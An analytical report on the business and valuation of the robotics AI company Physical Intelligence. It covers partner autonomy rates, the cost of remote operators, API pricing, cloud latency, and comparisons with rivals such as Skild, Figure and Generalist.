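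RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), citing Levine, reports that Weave's robot ran by itself 92% of the time and Ultra's packed 165 items an hour.

These results come from real orders and laundry, which makes them more useful than laboratory tests. But the partners measured their own robots and wrote their accounts for their supplier's website. The 96.4% figure also covers a single shift, and Ultra did not say how typical that shift was.

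### How many robots one person can help

If Ultra measures autonomy by time, as Weave does, its figure leaves 3.6% of the shift for human help, or about 17 minutes in eight hours. One remote operator could then cover at most 27 robots, provided their requests never overlapped.

Robot.com, a newer partner known for its campus delivery robots, expects to need far more human help. It has placed almost 40 wheeled humanoids with about a dozen customers and is developing a custom model for the robots with Physical Intelligence. Its chief executive, Felipe Chavez, expects them to be about 70% autonomous at first, according to Zhidongxi's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. The table compares the three companies, using the earlier assumption that an operator costs $50 an hour.

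| Company | Autonomy | Help per eight-hour shift | Most robots per operator | Operator cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | 96.4% | 17 minutes | 27 | $1.85 |
| Weave | 92% | 38 minutes | 12 | $4.17 |
| Robot.com, at first | 70% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 3 | $16.67 |

In practice, the robots would need more operators because they get stuck at random times. A standard queueing model, with random gaps between requests and random handling times, gives a rough estimate of the effect. With one operator for 27 of Ultra's robots, about three would be waiting for help at any moment, besides the one being helped. Each robot would work 86% of the time instead of 96%. With ten robots per operator, each would work 95% of the time, but the operator would cost $5 per robot-hour.

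Even this is optimistic, because the model assumes that robots get stuck independently, whereas a new type of packaging or a network failure could stop many at once. Operators also take breaks and need a moment to understand each scene. They can't pick up a parcel that has fallen out of the robot's reach, so the warehouse needs someone on site.

The autonomy rate leaves out mistakes that nobody notices. A robot that puts the wrong item in a box without asking for help counts as fully autonomous, and the customer pays for the return.

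### How the API works

Physical Intelligence opened its API in beta on 13 October 2026, and developers have to join a waiting list to use it. Developers with access upload demonstrations and fine-tune a model on them. The robot then connects to the model through a gateway, sends it camera images and receives movements to carry out.

The first version usually fails in some situations. In early projects, these included a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that fell off a scoop, and a part that landed in the wrong position. The developer then repeats the cycle with demonstrations of such cases.

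Almond, which makes a two-armed robot called Axol, went through this cycle for four days. By the end, Axol could remove the rough edges from spacers, a part used in Axol itself. Four days is very fast for a new manufacturing task, but it doesn't show that Axol can do the job unsupervised.

Robot.com's experience is a better guide to a full deployment, which takes the company 8 to 12 weeks. Its staff visit the customer to find tasks worth automating, then record data and fine-tune the model. Chavez said some tasks might need 50 hours of recordings. At $50 an hour, these would cost $2,500, which is not much for a business, so the main difficulties are time and expertise.

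The early users fall into two groups, and Ultra is in both. Physical Intelligence worked closely with companies such as Actor, whose wheel loader fills a dump truck at a site in Utah with nobody in the cab. It also gave 14 companies, including Almond, Chef Robotics and Formic, early access to the API to see whether they could improve their robots on their own. The progress of these 14 is better evidence about the business, because Physical Intelligence cannot send engineers to thousands of customers.

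### Delay and lost connections

Most of these projects, from Japan to Switzerland, ran the model in the cloud, and Physical Intelligence acknowledged that some had trouble with their network connections. The company also runs models for its own robots in the cloud rather than on the robot, and Vuong discusses why in Y Combinator's podcast *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026).

Modal (2026), a cloud-computing supplier, described how it does this for Physical Intelligence. An ordinary internet connection delivers data in order, so one lost packet holds up everything behind it. This can leave a robot waiting for its next movement, though the delay hardly matters for a web page. Modal and Physical Intelligence built a connection that stays open and avoids these stalls, adding only 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay.

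That is well within the roughly 113 milliseconds that π0.7 can spare in its slowest configuration, but the servers have to be nearby. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second. San Francisco is about 9,400 kilometers from Zurich, so a round trip would take about 94 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. Modal avoids this delay by running the model in a data center near the robots.

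Real-time chunking lets a robot keep moving while the model computes, which can compensate for a steady delay but not a lost connection. A chunk covers about a second of movement, so a robot that loses its connection for longer has to stop. Modal's figure comes from Physical Intelligence's own robots, and customers' networks may perform worse.

The alternative is to put a processor on each robot. Modal says this is reliable and makes faults easier to trace, but the customer has to buy the processors, and they limit the size of the model. Physical Intelligence has used the cloud to try models too large for its robots' own processors.

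### What customers would pay

The API had no published price in October 2026, according to 钛媒体's article *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"). Sacra likewise found no standard price per robot or uniform contract. Physical Intelligence may have private terms with some users, but the service is still a trial and not an established paid product.

Its costs set a rough minimum price. At the prices assumed earlier, the processors for one robot would cost $3 an hour, or $15 with goal images, and less if several robots shared them. Adding an operator who covers ten robots brings the total to between $8 and $20 an hour, excluding the robot, its maintenance and the supplier's profit. A customer could accept $8 where wages are high and the robot is nearly as fast as a person, but $20 would be much harder to justify.

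Jiabin, a robotics entrepreneur in Singapore whom 钛媒体 interviewed, expects robot makers to pay for testing but doubts that their customers will accept a continuing fee. Jiabin said labor in China is often so cheap that robots save little money even without such a fee. A robot maker might therefore use the API to find out what its hardware can do, then switch to something cheaper.

Others in the industry raised objections that a lower price would not resolve. Gashero, an engineer, argued that recordings of real work, including the failures, are among a robotics company's most valuable assets. A company that lets Physical Intelligence train on them would be improving a model that also serves its competitors. In return, its own robots may work better, as Weave's did when sharing data halved the interventions they needed. That trade suits a small company that mainly needs its robots to work better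 than it suits a large company whose main advantage is its data.

Some industrial and government customers do not allow data to leave their premises, so they would need a version that runs on their own computers. They also want to know who pays when a robot breaks something. If a supplier offers only logs and test results, the robot maker bears that risk.

### Giving away the older models

Developers who don't want to use the API can download π0 or π0.5 for free. Physical Intelligence (2025) released π0's code and weights in February 2025. The company said that 1 to 20 hours of data was enough to adapt π0 to a variety of tasks in its own experiments, but warned that the model "may or may not work for you". According to LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, π0's license allows commercial use.

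The company had practical reasons to release its models early. Hausman told Sequoia Capital that nobody can fully predict what such a model will be able to do, so it helps to have outsiders test it. Outsiders tried the models on driving, surgical robots and farm work, a wider range than Hausman had expected. Peak XV, a venture capital firm that hosted a talk by Hausman, called the early release "the highest-upside move they could make".

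Free models can also take customers away. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Multiverse Computing's compressed versions of π0.5 run on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, where the original ran out of memory. A robot running one of these versions needs no cloud service, so it has no hourly fee or network delay, and a customer with one simple job may never need a better model.

So far, though, the free models have probably brought Physical Intelligence more users than they have taken away. The API offers newer models, and both partners found π0.6 clearly better than π0.5. Most robotics companies also lack the staff to train even a free model well. Li (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, estimates that perhaps only a thousand people in China can make good use of the available training tools. Companies that have struggled with π0.5 already know how much work the API would save them.

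This advantage depends on Physical Intelligence staying ahead, and competitors can sell the same convenience. Dream Labs opened its own API in October 2026 and charges by working time. Dexmal, a Chinese company, upgraded its service on 3 November with tools for collecting data, training models and running them on customers' robots. Its training methods include Recap, which Physical Intelligence invented and published. Dexmal says robots using its service handle more than 1,200 packages an hour at over 99% success in a logistics application, but the figures come from Li's article, which is very favorable to the company.

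An API also makes suppliers easier to compare. A robot maker can give two suppliers the same recordings, run both models on the same machine and keep the better one. Physical Intelligence's published results lack this kind of independent test, which could help the company if π0.7 is as good as its own tests suggest. It would also put customers in a strong position to negotiate the price.

### No revenue yet

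Physical Intelligence had no revenue as of late October 2026, according to Dina's summary of what Bloomberg's sources said. The API had been open for only two weeks, so this is almost no evidence of whether developers will pay for it. Ultra, an earlier partner, described its robots as "revenue-generating" in February, so warehouses were already paying for work that π0.6 did, but apparently none of that money reached Physical Intelligence.

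Physical Intelligence may have accepted data and test results instead, which would be reasonable for a company with over a billion dollars in new funding and a shortage of recordings. Hausman has said the cost of data from working robots is "basically negative", because the work pays for itself. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, the partners have been keeping the income, while Physical Intelligence has received the data and paid to develop the model.

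The sources may have been ignoring small pilot fees. Even so, a lack of demand for robot software is not a sufficient explanation, since Physical Intelligence's rival Skild AI said in September that its run-rate revenue had passed $100 million. Physical Intelligence's decision to put research first probably explains more, but investors still don't know what a customer will pay for an hour of its model's work, or whether that will cover the cost of the processors.

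## Rivals' valuations and what an $11 billion price assumes

Physical Intelligence has no revenue, so an investor can judge its price by comparing it with what others have paid for similar companies, or by working out how large the company would have to become for the investment to pay off. The table compares its valuation with those of four American rivals.

| Company | Date | New money | Valuation | Product | Revenue |
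|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | September 2025 | Over $1 billion | $39 billion | Humanoid robots with its own software | No figure published |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | Over $14 billion | Models for many kinds of robot | Run-rate above $100 million in September 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | May 2026 | $1.05 billion | $11.2 to $11.5 billion | Models for many kinds of robot | None as of October 2026 |
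| FieldAI | October 2026 (not closed) | About $700 million | $10 billion | Models that let robots navigate without maps | Over $135 million, including signed contracts |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | Models for robots that handle objects | No figure published |

### Skild, the closest comparison

Skild, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2023, also wants to build one model that can control any robot. Its January round more than tripled its valuation in seven months, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026). Physical Intelligence's May price was about a fifth lower than Skild's, a small discount given that Skild already had paying customers. Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026) put the company's revenue at about $30 million, all of it added within a few months of 2025.

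By September, Skild's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $100 million. Its software ran on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, up from eight earlier in the year (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*).

The growth from $30 million to $100 million is hard to interpret. Skild dates its first commercial deployment to ten months before the September announcement, or about November 2025. If it had earned $30 million in the remaining seven weeks of the year, its run-rate would have been over $200 million, twice what it reported in September. The $30 million was therefore probably a run-rate too, or it included earlier contracts that Skild does not count as commercial deployments.

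The $100 million is also a lot for so few robots. Even if "hundreds" means 999, each robot brings in more than $100,000 a year. Few customers would pay that for software alone, so the total presumably includes machines, installation or staff. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* attributes 10% of the company's revenue to "mobility" and 4% to "Fetch solutions", and does not break down the other 86%.

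Little of the $100 million can have come from S1, the Skild model that most resembles π0.7, because Skild released it only weeks before announcing that figure. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for real-world use. Skild reports that S1 succeeds on 96% of tasks it has seen and 66% of new ones. Physical Intelligence reports similar success rates for π0.7, often above 90% on familiar tasks and 60% to 80% on new ones. Each company chose its own tests, so these numbers can't show which model is better, but they give no reason to think Physical Intelligence is far ahead.

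Skild's January valuation is 140 times its September run-rate. At the same multiple, Physical Intelligence would need a run-rate of about $80 million to justify its May valuation. The October talks would value Physical Intelligence, which has not yet earned anything, at about $20 billion, well above Skild's last known valuation.

### Figure and Generalist

Figure's $39 billion valuation is a poor yardstick for Physical Intelligence, even though it makes $11 billion look cheap. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* ("Figure's triple bubble"; 周, 2026) summarizes a Forbes profile of the company. Figure's founder had spoken of a fleet of robots at BMW, but BMW said one robot was working there, with a second taking over while the first charged. The robots did move about 90,000 parts.

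According to the same account, the terms of Figure's 2025 round set aside $1.2 billion for two little-known venture firms, neither of which had enough money. They raised it through investment pools set up just for Figure, and one accepted contributions as small as $100,000. People who join such a pool accept a price that somebody else negotiated, so their money is weak evidence that the price is right.

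In October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion in Figure, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B*, gives the pre-money valuation as $38 billion, the same as in 2025. That may be the 2025 number repeated by mistake. But one of Figure's directors described the new fundraising as an extension of the 2025 round, and companies usually sell shares in an extension at the original price.

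Generalist is a more awkward comparison for Physical Intelligence. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (Dotson, 2026) reports that it raised the money two weeks after Physical Intelligence's May round. Its co-founder Pete Florence helped create RT-2, the Google model that all five of Physical Intelligence's research founders worked on, and Generalist has the largest published collection of physical recordings. Yet investors valued it at $2 billion, less than a fifth of Physical Intelligence's valuation. Either one of the two prices is badly wrong, or investors saw something in Physical Intelligence besides its data and its founders' record, such as its results on many different robots.

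### Other makers, China and the technology giants

FieldAI's valuation may soon be five times what it was 14 months earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Robot software startup FieldAI is set to raise $700M*, describes FieldAI's product as software that runs other people's robots. FieldAI specializes in moving robots around a site, while Physical Intelligence concentrates on handling objects. HedgeCo.Net's *FieldAI Was Reported to Be Raising $700 Million* (2026) cites $135 million in combined revenue and signed contracts, but FieldAI may not collect the full amount for years.

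Robot makers' valuations vary just as widely. Agile Robots raised $500 million at an $8.5 billion valuation in November (Dotson, *Agile Robots raises $500M funding led by SoftBank at $8.5B valuation*, 2026). London's Humanoid raised $152 million at $1.35 billion in July (SiliconANGLE, *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories*, 2026). Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, is going public through a $2.5 billion merger with a listed shell company. The shell company's shareholders approved the deal on 2 November (Le Fil Robotique, *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC*, 2026). After the merger, Agility's share price will be a useful check on private valuations, because anyone will be able to read its accounts and sell its shares.

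Unitree, China's best-known robot maker, sought a lower valuation than Physical Intelligence and had more revenue. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Unitree was planning a stock market listing at a valuation of up to 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). Its founder had said that summer that annual revenue exceeded 1 billion yuan, so the listing would have valued the company at no more than about 50 times revenue. Another Chinese company, AgiBot, is a partner of Physical Intelligence but also develops its own learning methods. AgiBot has used its reinforcement learning system in a manufacturing pilot with Longcheer Technology, according to The Robot Report.

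Google DeepMind, Tesla and OpenAI also work on robots, but those programs have no separate valuations. Google DeepMind has been developing vision-language-action models called Gemini Robotics since 2025 and works with robot makers including Apptronik and Boston Dynamics. Tesla is building the body and software of its humanoid robot, Optimus. OpenAI is hiring for robotics, as Dina notes, and its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra can already control robots on basic tasks. All three can fund this work from much larger budgets, so they could sell robot models cheaply for years, while Physical Intelligence has to justify its whole valuation with such models.

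### The same investors on several sides

Two of these competitors have ties to Physical Intelligence. OpenAI bought shares in the seed round. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also owns CapitalG, the lead investor in the November 2025 round. Alphabet also supplies the open vision-language models inside π0 and its successors.

Bloomberg calls CapitalG Alphabet's "independent growth fund", so it presumably invests for profit rather than to help Google's laboratories. Its investment in Physical Intelligence suggests that it doesn't expect Google DeepMind to win the whole market. But Alphabet benefits if either one succeeds, so a failed bet on Physical Intelligence would hurt it less than it would hurt a fund with no other stake in robotics.

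Other investors have also backed more than one of these companies. Jeff Bezos, directly or through his investment firm, has backed Physical Intelligence, Skild, Generalist and FieldAI. Nvidia has backed Figure, Skild, Generalist and FieldAI, and it sells processors to much of the industry. Sequoia owns shares in both Physical Intelligence and Skild. Because of this overlap, the five prices in the table are not independent. An investor with shares in several of these companies also needs only one of them to do extremely well.

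Investors also had plenty of money. Robotics and physical AI startups raised $27.6 billion in 1,009 deals in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total, according to PitchBook figures cited in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O'Shei, 2026). The average deal was about $27 million, and Physical Intelligence's deal that year was 22 times as large. In 2026, Skild, Physical Intelligence, Generalist, Humanoid and Agile Robots alone raised $3.5 billion in completed rounds. O'Shei argues that multibillion-dollar valuations reflect "capital chasing a sector" rather than proven reliability in factories. If that is right, comparing these valuations can show only whether Physical Intelligence is expensive for a robotics company, because all of them could be too high.

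### What an investor at $11 billion needs

Suppose that an investor buys at a post-money valuation of $11 billion and wants to triple the money. Later rounds will add new shares and reduce the investor's stake. A reduction of 20% is a reasonable assumption, since two more rounds like the one in May would cause a reduction of about 17%, before counting new employee stock. The company would then have to be worth:

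3 × $11 billion ÷ (1 − 0.20) = $41 billion

If buyers at that point pay ten times annual revenue, the company needs $4.1 billion a year. If each robot brings in a $5,000 annual licence fee, that means about 825,000 robots. In general:

robots = (return × entry price) ÷ ((1 − dilution) × revenue multiple × licence fee)

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Company value | Annual revenue | Robots |
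|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $41 billion | $4.1 billion | 825,000 |
| Investor wants 5 times the money | $69 billion | $6.9 billion | 1.4 million |
| Later rounds dilute the stake by 40% | $55 billion | $5.5 billion | 1.1 million |
| Buyers pay 5 times revenue | $41 billion | $8.3 billion | 1.7 million |
| Buyers pay 20 times revenue | $41 billion | $2.1 billion | 413,000 |
| Licence costs $1,000 | $41 billion | $4.1 billion | 4.1 million |
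| Licence costs $20,000 | $41 billion | $4.1 billion | 206,000 |
| Investor buys at $20 billion | $75 billion | $7.5 billion | 1.5 million |

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use. Running 825,000 robots would mean running 18% of those in use, or 15% of all new ones for ten years at the 2024 rate. The comparison is rough because the count includes many robots that repeat one weld all day and don't need an AI model, and leaves out humanoids, delivery robots and most other machines outside factories.

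The number is far larger than any robot fleet now in operation, and more than 800 times the number of robots that run Skild's software. Humanoid signed a contract with the manufacturer Schaeffler for 1,000 to 2,000 robots by 2032, which SiliconANGLE called "massive".

The licence fee is the least certain assumption, and $5,000 may be too low. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a processor, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would use $6,000 of computing, so Physical Intelligence would lose money on the licence unless the robot shared a processor or carried its own. The $5,000 therefore has to be what remains after computing costs, especially since investors pay ten times revenue mainly for software companies that keep most of what they charge.

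Physical Intelligence could instead charge for finished work, as Skild apparently does. At $100,000 per robot, it would need about 41,000 robots to reach $4.1 billion in revenue. But much of that revenue would be spent on machines and staff, so buyers would pay a lower multiple of revenue for the company. At three times revenue, it would need 138,000 robots. That is still far fewer than 825,000, but Physical Intelligence would have to become the kind of operating company it has tried to avoid becoming.

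Tripling the money in five years is a return of 25% a year, but over ten years it is only 12%. The calculation also assumes that the company succeeds. If the chance of success were one in three and the shares were otherwise worthless, an investor who tripled their money in a success would only break even on average. For the investor to triple their money on average, the company would have to be worth about $124 billion if it succeeded. The liquidation preference helps investors a little, since they might recover part of their money if the company failed.

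### One model for every robot

Investors who accept such odds usually point to how large the payoff could be. CapitalG's essay on the investment describes human physical labor as "the largest addressable market in history", worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. The $4.1 billion would be less than 0.05% of that. Thrive looks for "counterfactual companies", whose success would make the world materially different, according to Sourcery's *Inside Thrive Capital*. Both are good reasons to want a stake, but they don't show how likely success is, and an investor could use them to justify a valuation of $50 billion as easily as $11 billion.

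*Laying the Foundation for a Billion Robots* (2025), by Emergence Capital, another shareholder, makes a more testable case. Emergence estimates that deploying a standard arm in heavy industry costs $150,000 to $200,000, about as much as the arm itself. Every new task requires planning, programming and testing on site. A general model could replace much of this work, which Emergence describes as a market of more than $30 billion. Physical Intelligence would need revenue equal to about a seventh of that market.

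If deployment costs $150,000, a customer could save money even if the model removed only half of that cost, because a licence at $5,000 a year would cost $50,000 over ten years. But $30 billion spread over 542,000 new robots a year averages only about $55,000 each, so ten years of licence fees would use up nearly all the possible savings on an average robot. Emergence reports that early pilots cut deployment from months to days, whereas Robot.com still expects 8 to 12 weeks.

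The obvious objection is that robot software depends on hardware in a way that phone software does not. Even Philip Clark, the Thrive partner who worked on the firm's investment in Physical Intelligence, argues that hardware companies can now become more defensible than software-only ones, according to Sourcery.

Hausman answered a version of this objection in the podcast with Sequoia Capital, arguing that the hardware was already good enough more than a decade ago, when robots could clean a whole house if a person controlled them remotely. His argument is convincing, but it does not show who will profit once the intelligence exists, because a company that controls both the robot and the model can charge for both.

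### Scarce researchers and improvement with use

Few people have built models like these, and CapitalG called Physical Intelligence the only company with the right team, technology and approach. At the May price, the valuation would be about $140 million for each of the roughly 80 people who worked there in January. But researchers can leave, and the company publishes its main methods. Sequoia has also made nearly the same argument for a competitor, Skild. Its *Partnering with Skild* describes the founders as two "elite researchers" who understood that robotics is a software problem.

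Improvement with use could justify a much larger lead. Robots record data as they work, the data improves the model, and the better model leads customers to use more robots. Laura Davis, who edits a trade magazine for manufacturers, is unimpressed with the pace. In *What We're Watching*, she notes that the company's valuation has more than doubled since she first covered it in 2024, while its robots are "still folding laundry". This is a little unfair, since π0.7 can now fold laundry on a robot that had no folding data, but it accurately describes what customers can see.

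It is also unclear how much a robot's experience in one job helps it with another. Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether a robot that learns to press coffee grounds better also gets better at folding boxes. Springenberg said that in this case it does not, though the same training method works for both. Hausman expects broader gains once data from many jobs goes back into the general model, an approach Skild AI also plans to take. Skild accepts that thousands more recordings of a robot opening the same bottle do little to improve that robot, but argues that a generalist model can still learn from them.

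π0.7 supports this view, because it performed worse without the recordings of specialist models. If the argument is right, however, the advantage goes to the company with the most varied robots at work. Skild has hundreds of them at more than 60 companies. Physical Intelligence depends on partners who may keep their data to themselves.

### The last 5%

Skild AI says that in its own deployments, it took a week to get a robot to cook its first egg and another two months to make it work reliably with different eggs and in different kitchens. It concludes that the last 5% of performance takes far more effort than the first 95%. Speed also matters, because one slow robot on a ten-station assembly line holds up the other nine stations. A robot that is 99.9% accurate but ten times too slow is useless there.

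Alfred Lin of Sequoia raised the worry with Hausman by comparing robots with self-driving cars. Cars completed a driving contest in 2007, but in 2025 they could only just get from San Francisco to Sequoia's office, using local roads. If general-purpose robots also took 18 years, an investor who tripled their money would earn about 6% a year.

Hausman replied that a robot doesn't have to be nearly as reliable as a driverless car, because a 95% success rate is fine for many tasks. But the example given, a laundry robot that folds one item in a hundred badly, has a 99% success rate. Ultra's robot packed 165 items an hour, so it would get about eight wrong every hour at 95%, compared with about two at 99%. Still, Hausman is right that most of these mistakes only lose money and don't kill anyone, so companies can start using robots much earlier than they could use driverless cars.

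Skild and Physical Intelligence disagree about when to pursue commercial applications. Skild argues that researchers learn what matters only by deploying robots. For example, it designed S1 to learn from a single video because its customers kept changing their parts and procedures, and retraining each time was impractical. Hausman fears that a startup that picks one application too early will take shortcuts to make it work and end up as a warehouse company, for instance. When asked what Physical Intelligence would sell, he told Sequoia Capital, "we don't know yet". Skild's revenue is the best evidence for its approach, but Skild has yet to show that S1 can earn money, so it hasn't disproved Hausman's point.

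Regulation may add to the cost. Popa notes that the European Union's Machinery Regulation will cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour" for the first time from 20 January 2027. A robot that keeps learning after delivery may have to meet extra requirements in the EU.

### Makers with their own models, and free ones

Physical Intelligence can't sell to a robot maker that has its own model. Figure, Tesla and Humanoid all develop their models in-house. Humanoid was founded only in 2024 and already has KinetIQ, a system for coordinating whole fleets. If companies like these win most of the large orders, the market for an independent supplier will include far fewer robots than the industry sells.

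Some established robot makers do want outside help. ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, which makes the UR5e arm used in the π0.7 folding test, are both working with Skild AI. This is good evidence of a market for what Physical Intelligence sells, but Skild is its closest competitor. Both makers could still use Physical Intelligence as a second supplier.

Cheap alternatives are a greater threat to the licence fee than to the number of customers. Anyone can download π0 and π0.5, Spirit AI's model has beaten π0.5 in an outside test, and Dexmal sells a service much like Physical Intelligence's. If competition pushed the fee down to $1,000, Physical Intelligence would need 4.1 million licensed robots, equal to 88% of all the industrial robots in use.

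Physical Intelligence's best defense is that a better model saves its customers money on human help. If an operator costs $50 an hour, raising a robot's autonomy from Weave's 92% to Ultra's 96.4% saves 4.4% of that, or $2.20, for every hour the robot works. Over a 2,000-hour year the saving is $4,400, which would cover most of a $5,000 licence. But the saving depends on how good the free models are. Once a free model reaches 96.4%, a paid model that needed no human help would save a customer only another $3,600 a year.
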